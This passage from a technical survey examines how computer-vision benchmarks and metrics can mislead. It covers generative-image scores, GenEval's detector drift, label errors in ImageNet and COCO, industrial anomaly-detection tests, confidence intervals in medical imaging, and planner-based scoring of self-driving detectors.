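Jia, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions*, compared DINOv2 features with a different approach. They trained a network to turn each picture into 128 codes from a vocabulary of 4,096. Their score, the Codebook Histogram Distance (CHD), compares how often each code occurs in real and generated pictures:

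$$\text{CHD}_{\text{1D}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{\sum_v \left(\sqrt{r_v}-\sqrt{g_v}\right)^2}$$

where r and g are the shares of code v in the real and generated sets. If there were only two codes, with shares of 50% each in real pictures and 80% and 20% in generated ones, the distance would be 0.23. A second part does the same for neighbouring pairs of codes, and CHD is the average of the two.

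The main test used nine generators and a set of real photographs from HPDv3, a large collection of human preferences. The last column below shows the results without the photographs, recalculated from the scores that Jia and colleagues report.

| Score | Rank correlation with preference | Without the real photographs |
|---|---|---|
| FID | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| CMMD | 0.53 | – |
| Fréchet distance on DINOv2 features | 0.78 | 0.75 |
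| CHD | 0.87 | 0.82 |

DINOv2 again did better than Inception, which supports Stein and colleagues' proposal. But with DINOv2, pictures from the generator Infinity scored as closer to real photographs than a second set of real photographs did, and the three most preferred generators ranked in reverse order. Their preference values were close (10.55, 10.43 and 10.26), so the reversal may not matter much.

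The preference values are a larger concern. They run from −7.46 to 11.48, which is not a scale people use to rate pictures. They look like the output of HPSv3, the reward model that accompanies this dataset. If so, the test measures agreement with predicted preference, and a score could do well by sharing the reward model's errors. Results on an older set of six generators don't settle the matter. Jia and colleagues report correlations of 0.77 for FID, 0.66 for DINOv2 and 0.83 for CHD, but the correlations calculated from the scores in the same table are about 0.26, 0.31 and 0.54. CHD ranks first in both cases, but FID falls from second to third, behind DINOv2.

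The team also trained a score for single pictures, called CMMS, on artificially damaged photographs. Across the HPDv3 generators, its rank correlation with human ratings was 0.87. Within pairs of pictures, people preferred the one with the better score only 61.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Averaging over thousands of pictures cancels many errors, so a score can rank generators well and still be a poor guide to which of two pictures to keep.

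Lee and Pak found that the trend in the distance depended on the reference photographs even when they used DINOv2 features. DINOv2 is a better default than Inception for photographs of everyday subjects, but switching to it does not remove the need for human ratings.

### How GenEval marks a picture

Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt (2023), in *GenEval*, used an object detector to check whether a generator follows its prompts. Their 553 prompts come from simple templates, such as "a photo of two clocks" or "a photo of a red car and a white sheep". The program marks each picture in a few steps:

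1. Mask2Former, a detector trained on COCO photographs, finds and outlines the objects. The program keeps detections with a confidence of at least 0.3.
2. For counting prompts it raises this threshold to 0.9, because the detector otherwise returns too many boxes.
3. For prompts about position, it compares the centres of the two boxes and requires a minimum distance between them.
4. For colours, it cuts out the object, replaces the background with grey, and asks CLIP which colour fits best.
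5. The picture passes only if every requested element is correct.

GenEval's final score is the average over six kinds of task. In a test with 1,200 pictures, the program agreed with human annotators 83% of the time, while two annotators agreed with each other 88% of the time. On the 860 pictures where all five annotators agreed, the program matched them 91% of the time. This was good evidence that the score was reliable for the generators of 2023, although the much simpler CLIPScore reached 80% overall. GenEval's advantage over CLIPScore was largest in counting, at 22 percentage points.

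### Drift as generators improved

Two years later, Kamath and colleagues checked whether this agreement still held. Three people judged each picture, for 23,226 judgements in total. For the two oldest generators, Stable Diffusion 2.1 and XL, GenEval's score was within about 3 points of the human score. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, it was 17.7 points below the human score. Papers that use GenEval often report improvements of only 2 or 3 points.

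The detector was trained on COCO, where dining tables usually appear from above with chairs or people around them. When Bagel generated a dining table that looked different, the detector labelled it a bench and the picture failed. The detector recognised objects more reliably in pictures from older generators. Kamath and colleagues call this growing mismatch between the detector and newer generators benchmark drift.

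GenEval's scores also hid how easy the test had become. When Gemini, Qwen-Image, Bagel and Flux.1-dev received longer, more detailed versions of the prompts, people judged at least 94.8% of each model's pictures correct. GenEval scored the same pictures between 79.6% and 87.2%, which wrongly suggested that the models had considerable room for improvement.

This drift arose because the detector was working outside the conditions in which people had checked it. It is mostly not Goodhart's law in the strict sense, since optimising a proxy typically raises the score faster than the quality, and here quality rose faster than the score. But training can exploit such drift. Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to a GenEval score of 95%, higher than the detector gave any of the generators that people found nearly perfect. Some of that gain therefore probably came from learning to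 draw objects in the way the detector recognises.

*EPIC* (2026) reports similar false failures for a newer system. GPT-5.5 accepted 190 of the 227 *EPIC* pictures that GenEval had failed. The judge was another model, and it checked only failures, so the audit does not measure how often GenEval passed incorrect pictures. The original detector is still used, for example in *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026).

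### GenEval 2

Kamath and colleagues wrote 800 harder prompts with three to ten elements each, such as "four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows". Half of the 40 objects in the prompts are not in COCO. People judged 85.3% of the best generator's individual elements correct, but only 35.8% of its pictures had every element right.

To mark the pictures automatically, a vision-language model answers one question per element, and the method, Soft-TIFA, takes the geometric mean of the probabilities it gives to the correct answers:

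$$\text{score} = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{N} p_i\right)^{1/N}$$

Soft-TIFA takes the geometric mean of the probabilities that each element of the prompt appears in the image, so one missing element lowers the score sharply. Probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.43, while their ordinary average is 0.63. Given one image that people accepted and one that they rejected, Soft-TIFA scores the accepted image higher 94.5% of the time, compared with 92.4% for VQAScore, which asks a single question about the whole prompt.

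Kamath and colleagues also tested three generations of the vision-language model as judges. With VQAScore, each judge's scores agreed well with human ratings for image generators older than the judge, and less well for newer ones. Replacing the object detector with a more modern judge therefore delays the drift from human ratings but does not prevent it. Soft-TIFA's agreement with human ratings declined less, but the judges tested span little more than a year, and the team expects that it may drift too.

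Soft-TIFA is still better at ranking generators than at measuring how often they succeed. It gives Gemini, the best generator, 44.6% on the new prompts without rewriting, but people judged 31.0% of Gemini's pictures fully correct. Reading the score as a success rate would overestimate Gemini's success by almost half.

### The raters and what they overlook

Human ratings reflect how pictures look to people better than automatic scores do, but they are still a proxy. Their quality depends partly on how the raters are recruited. *What You See is What You Read?* (2023) accepted online workers from four English-speaking countries who had more than 5,000 approved tasks and an approval rate above 98%. Stein and colleagues cite research that screening by reputation in this way is ineffective and that training people on the task works best, so they included practice pictures.

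Of the 897 participants who shared their details, 64% were under 30. The team reports no significant difference in performance between demographic groups, but the 46 people aged 50 or over made more mistakes than the others, by about half a standard deviation. That difference is roughly three standard errors, so age may well matter, and older viewers could have a different error rate on the same generator's images.

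Agreement between raters also needs a correction for chance. Cohen's κ provides one for two raters:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where p<sub>o</sub> is the observed share of agreement and p<sub>e</sub> the share expected by chance. Suppose two raters agree on 88% of pictures. If each says "correct" half the time, chance alone gives 50% and κ is 0.76. If each says "correct" 90% of the time, chance gives 82% and κ is only 0.33. As generators improve and nearly every picture passes, a high percentage of agreement therefore means less. The material matters as well. In *What You See is What You Read?*, raters agreed most on one set of altered COCO captions and least on DrawBench, a set of difficult prompts.

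Raters' standards can change over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) studied votes on 18 unchanged chat models. The share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.4 percentage points a month, and the rise was significant for 17 of the models. Subtracting the trend on pairs of other unchanged models reduced the average to 0.2 points. The votes concerned text, but raters may become pickier about pictures too. Including some old pictures in each new round of ratings would reveal such a change.

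People who choose quickly may also favour strong colours and contrast over correct detail. In *Object-Attribute Binding in Text-to-Image Generation*, a comparison took about 20 to 40 seconds, which may be too short to notice an extra finger in a busy scene. The evidence for this bias is indirect. Hong and colleagues found that training on the reward model HPS produced oversaturated colours and did not remove distorted limbs. Either the people whose choices were used to train HPS liked such pictures, or the model did not capture their preferences correctly. Asking people to judge the same pairs at a glance and again without a time limit would help show which explanation is right.

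Raters who see one picture at a time cannot detect some faults, such as copying from the training set. A generator that returned its own training photographs would reach the ideal error rate of 50% in a real-or-fake test. Stein and colleagues searched for copies directly and found that most of the CIFAR-10 generators had reproduced training images exactly. Three automatic scores meant to detect such copying were unreliable, so the team recommends the direct search, although it is laborious and needs tuning for each dataset.

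## Audits of test sets and of published comparisons

Benchmarks score classifiers and detectors by how well their outputs match ground-truth labels, which people make and sometimes get wrong. Random labeling mistakes lower every system's score by a similar amount, but predictable ones do more harm because a network can learn to repeat them and score higher.

Suppose a test set has 1,000 images and annotators mislabeled 30 of them in the same way, for example by calling wolves huskies.

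| | Correctly labelled images right (of 970) | Wrong labels repeated (of 30) | True classes named (of 30) | Accuracy on given labels | Accuracy on corrected labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 900 | 20 | 5 | 92.0% | 90.5% |
| Model B | 905 | 5 | 20 | 91.0% | 92.5% |

Model A scores higher only because it reproduces the annotators' mistake. This can happen even if it was never trained on the test set, because training and test labels usually come from the same annotation process.

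### Label errors in ImageNet

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, searched ten common test sets for wrong labels. For ImageNet, they used the 50,000 validation photographs, which most researchers treat as the test set. They used the predictions of a classifier, ResNet-50, to flag 5,440 photographs whose labels looked doubtful. Five paid online workers then reviewed each one, choosing the given label, the classifier's suggestion, both or neither. If fewer than three workers accepted the given label, it counted as an error.

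That left 2,916 errors, or 5.8% of the photographs. A majority of workers preferred the classifier's suggestion for 1,428 of them, thought both labels fitted 597 and thought neither fitted 293. The workers reached no majority on the other 598. Error rates in the other image sets ranged from 0.15% for MNIST's handwritten digits to an estimated 10% for QuickDraw, a collection of sketches.

The workers saw only flagged photographs, so experts also reviewed a sample of the rest and found problems with 16% of the labels. Northcutt and colleagues therefore estimate that close to 20% of ImageNet's validation labels are faulty. Many of these labels belong to photographs that show objects of two classes. The experts preferred a specific different label for only 3.2% of the unflagged photographs they reviewed.

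Correcting the labels barely changed the overall order of 34 published classifiers. On the 1,428 photographs with a clear correction, however, the order nearly reversed, because the classifiers that ranked higher by the original labels had repeated more of the annotators' mistakes. NASNet fell from first place by the original labels to 29th by the corrected ones, while ResNet-18 rose from last to first.

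The selection method may partly explain the size of this reversal. A photograph entered this group only if ResNet-50 suggested a different label and the workers agreed with it. This favors ResNet-50, which came second by the corrected labels, and probably its smaller relative ResNet-18. Northcutt and colleagues also leave open why the stronger classifiers copy more label errors. These classifiers may fit the training labels more closely, or their designers may have kept whatever raised accuracy on the flawed test. Only the second explanation would be Goodhart's law in the strict sense.

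Photographs with corrected labels make up 2.9% of the ImageNet test set, once those without an agreed label are removed. ResNet-18 would overtake ResNet-50 if that share rose to about 9%. ImageNet has too few label errors to reverse the ranking, but a company's hastily labelled data may have enough.

### Redrawing COCO's masks

COCO's ground truth for instance segmentation is a set of masks marking each object's pixels. Singh, Yadav and colleagues (2024) inspected thousands of these masks in *Benchmarking Object Detectors with COCO*. The original annotators had clicked around each object, and straight lines joined the clicks, so the edges are coarse. Their drawing tool could not cut holes, so the holes in scissor handles are filled in. Some masks of a television include the figurines in front of it, but others leave them out. Many objects have no mask or share one with their neighbours.

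Singh's team built a corrected version, COCO-ReM. SAM, a general segmentation network, redrew the outlines, and the researchers looked at every mask in the validation set and repaired about 900 of them. They added missing objects from LVIS, which covers the same photographs, and from detectors trained on LVIS. The number of labelled objects rose from 36,781 to 40,689. The team then scored fifty published detectors on both versions. These eight had the highest AP on the old masks:

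| Detector | Design | AP, old masks | AP, COCO-ReM | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OneFormer InternImage-H | query-based | 52.0 | 59.7 | 1 | 1 |
| Cascade ViTDet-H | region-based | 51.0 | 56.7 | 2 | 2 |
| ViTDet-H | region-based | 50.2 | 55.9 | 3 | 5= |
| Cascade ViTDet-L | region-based | 50.0 | 55.4 | 4 | 7 |
| Mask2Former Swin-L | query-based | 49.7 | 56.4 | 5 | 4 |
| OneFormer DiNAT-L | query-based | 49.2 | 56.5 | 6= | 3 |
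| ViTDet-L | region-based | 49.2 | 54.5 | 6= | 8 |
| OneFormer Swin-L | query-based | 48.9 | 55.9 | 8 | 5= |

All fifty detectors scored higher on the new masks. Region-based detectors, which first draw a box and then a mask inside it, gained 5.3 to 5.7 points. Query-based detectors, which predict masks from the whole image, gained 6.7 to 7.7. The top two kept their places, but the order below them changed a lot. A researcher choosing between the two designs by their scores on the old masks could easily have picked the one with coarser outlines.

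The sharper edges account for the higher scores. When the team changed only the outlines, the average AP of four strong detectors rose from 49.6 to 57.3. Adding the missing objects then lowered it to 55.6. The detectors scored about the same on both versions at an IoU threshold of 0.5, but the gains came at 0.75 and above, where a coarse ground-truth mask can cause an accurate prediction to be counted as wrong.

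AP fell in 11 of the 80 categories, including scissors and dining tables. The detectors had learned from COCO's training masks to fill in the handles of scissors and to count the dishes as part of the table, both of which had raised their scores against the old ground truth.

COCO-ReM may have its own bias, because a detector could score higher simply because its mask edges resemble SAM's. To support the new ranking, Singh and colleagues compare pictures of masks from Cascade ViTDet-L and Mask2Former, and Mask2Former's are visibly sharper. They also cite a finding by SAM's developers that people preferred SAM's masks to those of a ViTDet detector with a higher COCO score. Neither comparison is a blind rating of the detectors that swapped ranks.

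### Missing objects in detection test sets

*Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, September 2026) provides new labels for COCO, Pascal VOC and the street-scene datasets Cityscapes and KITTI. Annotators marked every possible object with a point, others drew boxes around the points, and at least 11 people then judged the class of each box. The number of labeled objects rose by 5% on Cityscapes, 9% on Pascal VOC, 40% on COCO and 60% on KITTI. Missing boxes were the most common error in the original labels of all four datasets, and wrong class names were rare.

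Penquitt's team counted 51,487 objects in the COCO photographs where Singh's team had counted 40,689. Both teams set out to label everything, so even careful auditors disagree about what counts as an object. Most of the disputed objects are small or hard to identify. The number of objects missing from COCO's original labels falls from 16,219 to 2,685 if one counts only those at least 40 pixels high on which annotators largely agreed.

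The new labels also depend on whether annotators saw a suggested class. Seeing one made them more likely to choose it, by 16.8 percentage points for COCO's kitchen objects. A statistical correction reduced this effect to 7.2 points.

Penquitt and colleagues report that rankings remained largely stable, which is true of COCO but not of KITTI. These are the AP values:

| Detector | COCO, original | COCO, new | KITTI, original | KITTI, new |
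|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | 56.9 | 52.1 | 29.2 | 39.4 |
| RT-DETR-L | 52.4 | 47.2 | 78.5 | 27.3 |
| YOLOv8-L | 51.7 | 47.8 | 74.7 | 26.7 |
| Faster R-CNN | 47.1 | 43.1 | 65.3 | 26.7 |
| YOLOv8-World v2 | 44.5 | 43.8 | 19.9 | 24.4 |
| OWL-ViT | 28.7 | 28.6 | 9.3 | 9.6 |

On COCO, only two pairs of closely ranked detectors swapped places. On KITTI, the detectors fine-tuned for the dataset lost more than half their AP, and Grounding DINO, which finds objects from a text description, rose from fourth to first.

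The KITTI result partly reflects a change of task. The original labels mark some areas as "don't care", and the new ones include the objects there. A detector that had learned to ignore those areas was following the benchmark's rules. But distant cars in those areas still matter to a driver, so a score of 78.5 was a poor measure of how many of the objects on the street the detector could find.

Audits like these take a lot of work, and automatic searches for label errors cannot yet replace them. An earlier study by the same group, *From Label Error Detection to Correction* by Penquitt, Klees and Kondermann (2025), found that the best methods missed up to 66% of the errors.

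### New photographs for an old test

For about a decade, researchers kept the classifiers that did best on the same ImageNet photographs. If this had caused overfitting, later classifiers would owe more of their accuracy to quirks of the test, and their lead over earlier ones would shrink on new photographs. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) checked this with new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10. For ImageNet, the team took 10,000 photographs from the same website and a similar period, and gave online workers nearly the same instructions as the original team had.

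Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10, but the classifiers kept almost the same order. A straight line describes the ImageNet results well:

$$\text{new accuracy} = 1.11 \times \text{original accuracy} - 20.2\%$$

A classifier with 70% accuracy on the original test would get about 57.5% on the new one, and a classifier with 80% would get about 68.6%, so a ten-point lead grew to about 11 points. On CIFAR-10, the slope of new accuracy against original accuracy was 1.69, so leads grew even more. If overfitting had worsened over the years, the slope would have been below 1.

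With 10,000 photographs, chance can explain a difference of about one point, not eleven. Recht and colleagues suspected that their photographs were slightly harder. They had recorded each photograph's selection frequency, the share of workers who picked it out as an example of its class, and they built three versions of the test with different frequencies:

| How the team chose photographs | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
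|---|---|---|
| To match the original test | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Highest frequency in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The labels are correct in all three versions, but accuracy varies by about 14 points. Accuracy on one test set is therefore a poor guide to accuracy on another, even when models rank in the same order on both.

In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) later found a statistical cause for much of the drop. A frequency based on a handful of workers is noisy, and many of the new photographs in the pool were doubtful. Some of these matched the original test's frequency only by luck, so the new test was harder than it looked. This is the regressional mechanism again, in the choice of photographs instead of models. After correcting for this bias, they could not explain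 about 3.6 of the 11.7 points. In *Cold Case*, Yadav and Bottou (2019) reconstructed 50,000 lost MNIST test digits and found, like Recht's team, that error rates were slightly higher but the ranking of models was broadly reliable.

These results are strong evidence that ImageNet's ranking of classifiers remained useful after years of competition on the same test. Selection on ImageNet accuracy mostly found better classifiers. Recht and colleagues suggest that the classifiers people train may be too similar for selection to find many that fit the test by accident. They acknowledge that their data cannot rule out that reusing the test imposes the same penalty on every classifier. Their photographs also come from the same source as the old ones, so the experiment does not show how well the classifiers would do on pictures from a factory or a hospital.

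### Industrial inspection

Factories use cameras to find scratches, dents and missing parts. Defects are rare and varied, so developers often train a program only on images of flawless products, then use it to score how abnormal each new image, and each pixel, looks. The standard test has been MVTec AD, which covers 15 kinds of product and texture. *MIAD* (2022), a paper that introduces another inspection dataset, reports that MVTec AD has 3,629 training images and a test set of 467 flawless and 1,258 defective images.

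The usual score for whole images is AUROC, the area under the curve that plots detected defects against false alarms. It equals the chance that a random defective image gets a higher abnormality score than a random flawless one, so guessing gives 50%. *Noise & pattern* (2025) compares 16 methods, 13 of which reach 100% on leather. Several recent methods average between 99.5% and 99.9% on the ten kinds of object.

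At that level the test can hardly separate one method from another. It has only about 31 flawless images per product, so a single odd photograph can decide which method leads. The test also can't measure the false-alarm rates that matter on a production line, because even a 1% rate would amount to fewer than five of its 467 flawless images. If one product in 1,000 is defective, a program that catches 99% of defects and wrongly rejects 1% of good products will raise about ten false alarms for every real defect.

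Scores for locating the defect have an additional problem, because nearly all pixels are normal. In an image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels with a scratch of 2,000 pixels, a program might give its highest abnormality scores to 10,000 pixels of harmless glare and its next highest to the scratch. It could not then mark any of the scratch without marking all the glare.

| Score | Result |
|---|---|
| AUROC over pixels | 0.99 |
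| AU-PRO, up to 30% false alarms | 0.97 |
| AU-PRO, up to 5% false alarms | 0.80 |
| Best possible F1 over pixels | 0.29 |

The glare is five times as large as the scratch but covers only 1% of the normal pixels, so it barely affects AUROC. AU-PRO averages the share of each defect that the program has marked, so a large defect doesn't outweigh a small one. This average is taken over false-alarm rates from zero up to a limit, and lowering the limit makes the glare count for more. F1 does not count correctly unmarked pixels.

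*The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* (Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best methods on the older tests were often less than one percentage point apart in AU-PRO. The replacement, MVTec AD 2, has eight harder scenarios with more than 8,000 images, including transparent, reflective and overlapping objects. Each scenario comes in at least four lighting conditions. MVTec, the company behind the dataset, keeps some of the true defect masks secret and scores submissions on its own server. *SuperADD* (2026), an entry in a competition on this dataset, explains that one secret test uses the same lighting as the training images and another mixes in lighting absent from them.

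Scores were much lower on MVTec AD 2 than on MVTec AD. *SuperAD* (2025), an earlier competition entry, cites an AU-PRO of 58.7% for EfficientAD and 53.8% for PatchCore, two established methods, with false alarms limited to 5%. The score of a third method, MSFlow, fell by 51.1% when the lighting varied. The stricter limit explains part of the gap between the datasets, since results on MVTec AD often use 30%. However, image AUROC, which has no such limit, also fell. *Reproducing INP-Former* (2026) reports that a recent method reached 99.67% on MVTec AD but only 62% to 66% on MVTec AD 2, even after retraining on the new products.

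Other new tests gave similar results. *Visual Prompting Meets Feature Reconstruction-Based Anomaly Detection with Dual-Teacher Supervision* (2026) kept the products and defects of MVTec AD but replaced the backgrounds with random textures. Scores fell by 1.7 to 16 points, and some methods changed rank. In *Kaputt*, Hofer (2025) found that no anomaly detection method got above 56.96% AUROC on a large dataset whose items vary widely in kind and position.

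Harder images lower scores whether or not anyone has overfitted, so the drop alone does not establish Goodhart's law. Testing for overfitting would require new photographs of the original products under the original conditions, much as Recht's team collected new test images for ImageNet. The evidence shows that 99% on MVTec AD was a poor guide to performance under changing light or on varied goods, neither of which the dataset included.

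### Rankings that depend on the scoring rule

Medical imaging researchers often compare methods in public competitions called challenges. Maier-Hein and colleagues (2018) analysed 150 of these in *Why rankings of biomedical image analysis competitions should be interpreted with care*. They found that an algorithm's rank often depended on the test cases, the experts who drew the ground truth, and how the organisers turned scores into a ranking.

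Suppose method A has Dice scores of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.50 on three scans, and method B has 0.90 on all three. B wins on average Dice, with 0.90 against 0.80. If the organisers rank the methods on each scan and average the ranks, A wins because it is better on two of the three scans. Both rules are reasonable, but a surgeon would probably want to know about the scan where A failed.

In industrial inspection, too, the choice of score can change which method leads. *Reproducing INP-Former* compares two versions of one method that differ in a single setting. One version has the higher AU-PRO at the 5% limit in seven of MVTec AD 2's eight categories, but each version has the higher image AUROC in four. A team that picks the score after seeing such results can nearly always find one on which its own version leads.

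### Differences smaller than the sampling error

A test set is a sample, and another sample would have given slightly different scores. If a classifier gets a share p of n images right, the standard error of its accuracy is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

and a 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors to either side. On the original ImageNet test, the classifier PNASNet led with 82.9%, and NASNet had 82.5%. On the 10,000 new photographs, both had 72.2%. The standard error there is 0.45 points, which gives an interval from 71.3% to 73.1% for each. In the new ranking, NASNet is first and PNASNet third, but the data give no reason to prefer either.

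Comparing two separate intervals is a little crude, because both classifiers were tested on the same photographs. Only photographs that one classifier got right and the other got wrong can separate them. Suppose there were 1,000 of these among the 10,000 new photographs. If the classifiers were equally good, chance alone would typically produce a lead of about √1,000, or 32 photographs (0.32 points), so PNASNet's original lead of 0.4 points would be unremarkable on a test of this size. At the same rate of disagreement, the classifiers would differ on 5,000 of the original 50,000 photographs, and chance would typically produce a lead of 0.14 points. A lead of 0.4 points there would probably be real, although the two published intervals overlap.

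Medical test sets are usually much smaller. In *Confidence intervals uncovered*, Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2024) read all 221 segmentation papers from the 2023 conference of MICCAI, the main society for medical image computing. More than half did not assess the variability of their results, and only one reported confidence intervals. The team estimated the missing intervals for average Dice from the published results. The median interval was 0.03 wide, about three times the median gap between the best method and the runner-up.

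Many of the claimed improvements may still be real, since methods tested on the same scans share much of their variation, as the two classifiers do. But the papers do not report the paired differences, so readers cannot tell which improvements are real.

The US Food and Drug Administration requires confidence intervals from companies that seek approval for AI-enabled devices, according to *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026). The study compares common methods for computing these intervals and warns that some are unreliable in certain settings. An interval also applies only to patients like those in the test set, so a narrow interval does not guarantee similar performance on another hospital's scans.

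### Choosing a score to fit the task

*Metrics Reloaded* (Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues, 2024), written by a large international group of researchers, provides a method for choosing scores. Users first describe their problem in a structured form called a fingerprint, which records, for example, how small the structures are, how rare each class is, whether a miss is worse than a false alarm, and how reliable the ground truth is. Users then follow decision guides to find scores for classification, detection or segmentation that suit the fingerprint.

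The same positional error lowers Dice more for a small structure than for a large one. If a program marks a square lesion of 3 by 3 pixels one pixel too far to the right, six of the nine pixels overlap and Dice is 0.67. The same shift on a square of 30 by 30 pixels gives 0.97. An average over both would mostly reflect how many small lesions the test set contains. For segmentation, the group therefore recommends combining an overlap score such as Dice with one that measures the distance between the outlines, which is the same for both lesions in this example.

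## Testing detection scores against driving

A self-driving car needs a detector to reach its destination without hitting anything, so researchers can check a detection score against how well the car drives. They install several detectors in turn in a simulated car, count the collisions, and see whether the car drives better with the detectors that have better scores.

A detector's AP is likely to be an imperfect guide to how well a car drives with it, because AP gives objects the same weight wherever they are. Missing a pedestrian ten metres ahead lowers it by as much as missing one on the pavement far behind. If the test set has as many cars as pedestrians, missing a parked car behind lowers the overall score by about as much too. The same is true of false detections. A car would hardly move if its detector always reported a phantom object just in front of it. But Philion, Kar and Fidler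 (2020) point out in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* that such a detector gets roughly the same mAP as one that always reports the phantom 30 metres behind the car.

### The nuScenes Detection Score

*nuScenes* (2019) introduced a dataset of 1,000 short drives in Boston and Singapore, recorded with cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner). It also introduced the nuScenes Detection Score (NDS), which matches predicted boxes to true ones by the distance between their centres on the ground instead of by IoU. A pedestrian takes up so little ground that a slightly misplaced box may not overlap the true one at all, which gives an IoU of 0. NDS averages AP over distance limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres, so a box that is 0.7 metres off is a miss at the first limit and a hit at the other three.

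The score then adds five measures of how well the correct boxes describe their objects. *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) gives the formula, which in slightly different notation is

$$\text{NDS} = \frac{1}{10}\left[5\,\text{mAP} + \sum_{k=1}^{5}\left(1 - \min(1, E_k)\right)\right]$$

The E<sub>k</sub> are the average errors in position (in metres), size, orientation (in radians), velocity (in metres per second) and attributes, such as whether a person is sitting or standing. With an mAP of 0.50 and errors of 0.30, 0.25, 0.40, 0.30 and 0.20, the five terms add up to 3.55, and NDS is (2.5 + 3.55)/10, or 0.605.

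A self-driving car has to predict where other vehicles will be in two seconds, which depends on their velocity and orientation, and mAP measures neither. NDS includes both, but it caps the velocity error at 1, so an average error of 10 metres per second lowers the score no more than an error of 1. NDS also depends little on where the missed objects are. Philion and colleagues took the true boxes, deleted five vehicles from each scene, and varied how near or how fast the deleted vehicles were, and NDS stayed roughly the same.

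### Scoring a detector through a planner

Philion and colleagues proposed to let a planner decide which mistakes matter. Their score, planning KL-divergence (PKL), works like this:

1. They train a planner, a network that predicts where a car will drive, on 1.2 million recorded trajectories. Its inputs are a map and the boxes of surrounding objects over the past two seconds.
2. The planner receives the true boxes for a scene. For each of a series of moments over about four seconds, it returns the probability that the car will be in each 0.3-metre square of a grid.
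3. The same planner receives the detector's boxes for the same scene and returns a second set of probabilities.
4. A program measures the KL divergence between the two predictions at each moment and adds up the results. The detector's PKL is the average over all scenes.

As a formula, the PKL of one scene is

$$\text{PKL} = \sum_{0 < \Delta \leq T} D_{\text{KL}}\left(p(x_{t+\Delta} \mid o^*)\,\|\,p(x_{t+\Delta} \mid \hat{o})\right)$$

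where x is the car's position, o* the true objects, ô the detected ones, and T how far ahead the planner looks. Lower is better, and a perfect detector gets 0. Suppose there are only two possible positions, and the planner with the true boxes gives a 90% chance of driving on and 10% of stopping. A phantom car ahead changes this to 20% and 80%, for a divergence of 1.15. A phantom behind the car changes it to 88% and 12%, for a divergence of only 0.002.

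PKL rose when Philion's team deleted near or fast vehicles, though no one had programmed it to. It also flagged different scenes as failures than detection scores did. MEGVII, then a leading detector, scored worst when a false box made the truck ahead appear to be reversing, so the planner expected to stop. One of its best scores came from a scene with several falsely detected pedestrians, which didn't matter because the car was waiting at a traffic light.

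The ranking of whole detectors changed much less. *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics* (2020) compared three of them on nuScenes:

| Detector | mAP, all scenes | PKL, all scenes | mAP, car standing still | PKL, car standing still |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noah | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| MEGVII | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.49 | 0.13 |
| MonoDIS | 0.30 | 1.79 | 0.37 | 0.53 |

Overall, PKL and mAP rank the detectors in the same order. When the car stands still, Noah and MEGVII swap places on PKL, but the difference is tiny. More noticeably, MEGVII's PKL increases tenfold, from 0.13 when the car stands still to 1.35 in the slowest range of movement, while its mAP hardly changes. A detector's average PKL therefore depends heavily on how much of the test the car spends standing still. The planner also isn't given the car's route, so at a junction its output may be split between turning left and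 right for reasons unrelated to the detector.

To compare PKL with human judgement, Philion's team showed online workers pairs of two-second animations of the same scene, each with a different set of detection errors, and asked which was more dangerous. The team created the errors artificially by adding small random shifts and rotations, giving each object a 5% chance of being missed, and inserting one false box per frame. They chose 75 scenes on which PKL and NDS disagreed, and 79% of the 730 responses agreed with PKL.

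This is good evidence that PKL matches people's idea of danger better than NDS does when the two conflict. It doesn't show how often they conflict for real detectors, because the team selected cases where the two metrics disagreed. Some workers also misread the task, commenting for example that the car "runs into an object" when the animation showed a false detection. The study involved no driving, so the workers judged only apparent danger.

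### Sixteen detectors in a simulated car

In *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023) measured how well a simulated car drove with different lidar detectors. They trained eight detector designs and saved each one halfway through training and at the end, which gave 16 detectors. They tested each detector in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, on 36 routes of about 1.5 kilometres in heavy traffic. Everything else stayed the same, including the planner, a network called PlanT. The car got its lane and the state of the traffic lights directly from the simulator, so it only had to detect other road users.

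The team recorded the number of collisions and CARLA's driving score, which combines how much of the route the car completed with penalties for collisions and traffic offences. The table gives the strength of the correlation with each, ignoring its sign:

| Detection score | Correlation with driving score | Correlation with collisions |
|---|---|---|
| NDS (centre distance of 1 metre, no attributes) | 0.852 | 0.907 |
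| AP | 0.805 | 0.903 |
| Average displacement of the plan | 0.784 | 0.770 |
| AP weighted by orientation | 0.742 | 0.894 |
| Final displacement of the plan | 0.703 | 0.653 |

The two displacement scores are planner-centric. Like PKL, they compare the plan made from the true boxes with the plan made from the detected ones, but measure the distance between the two paths in metres. Schreier's team did not test PKL. They conclude that AP and NDS are useful for rough comparisons and warn against relying on planner-centric scores alone.

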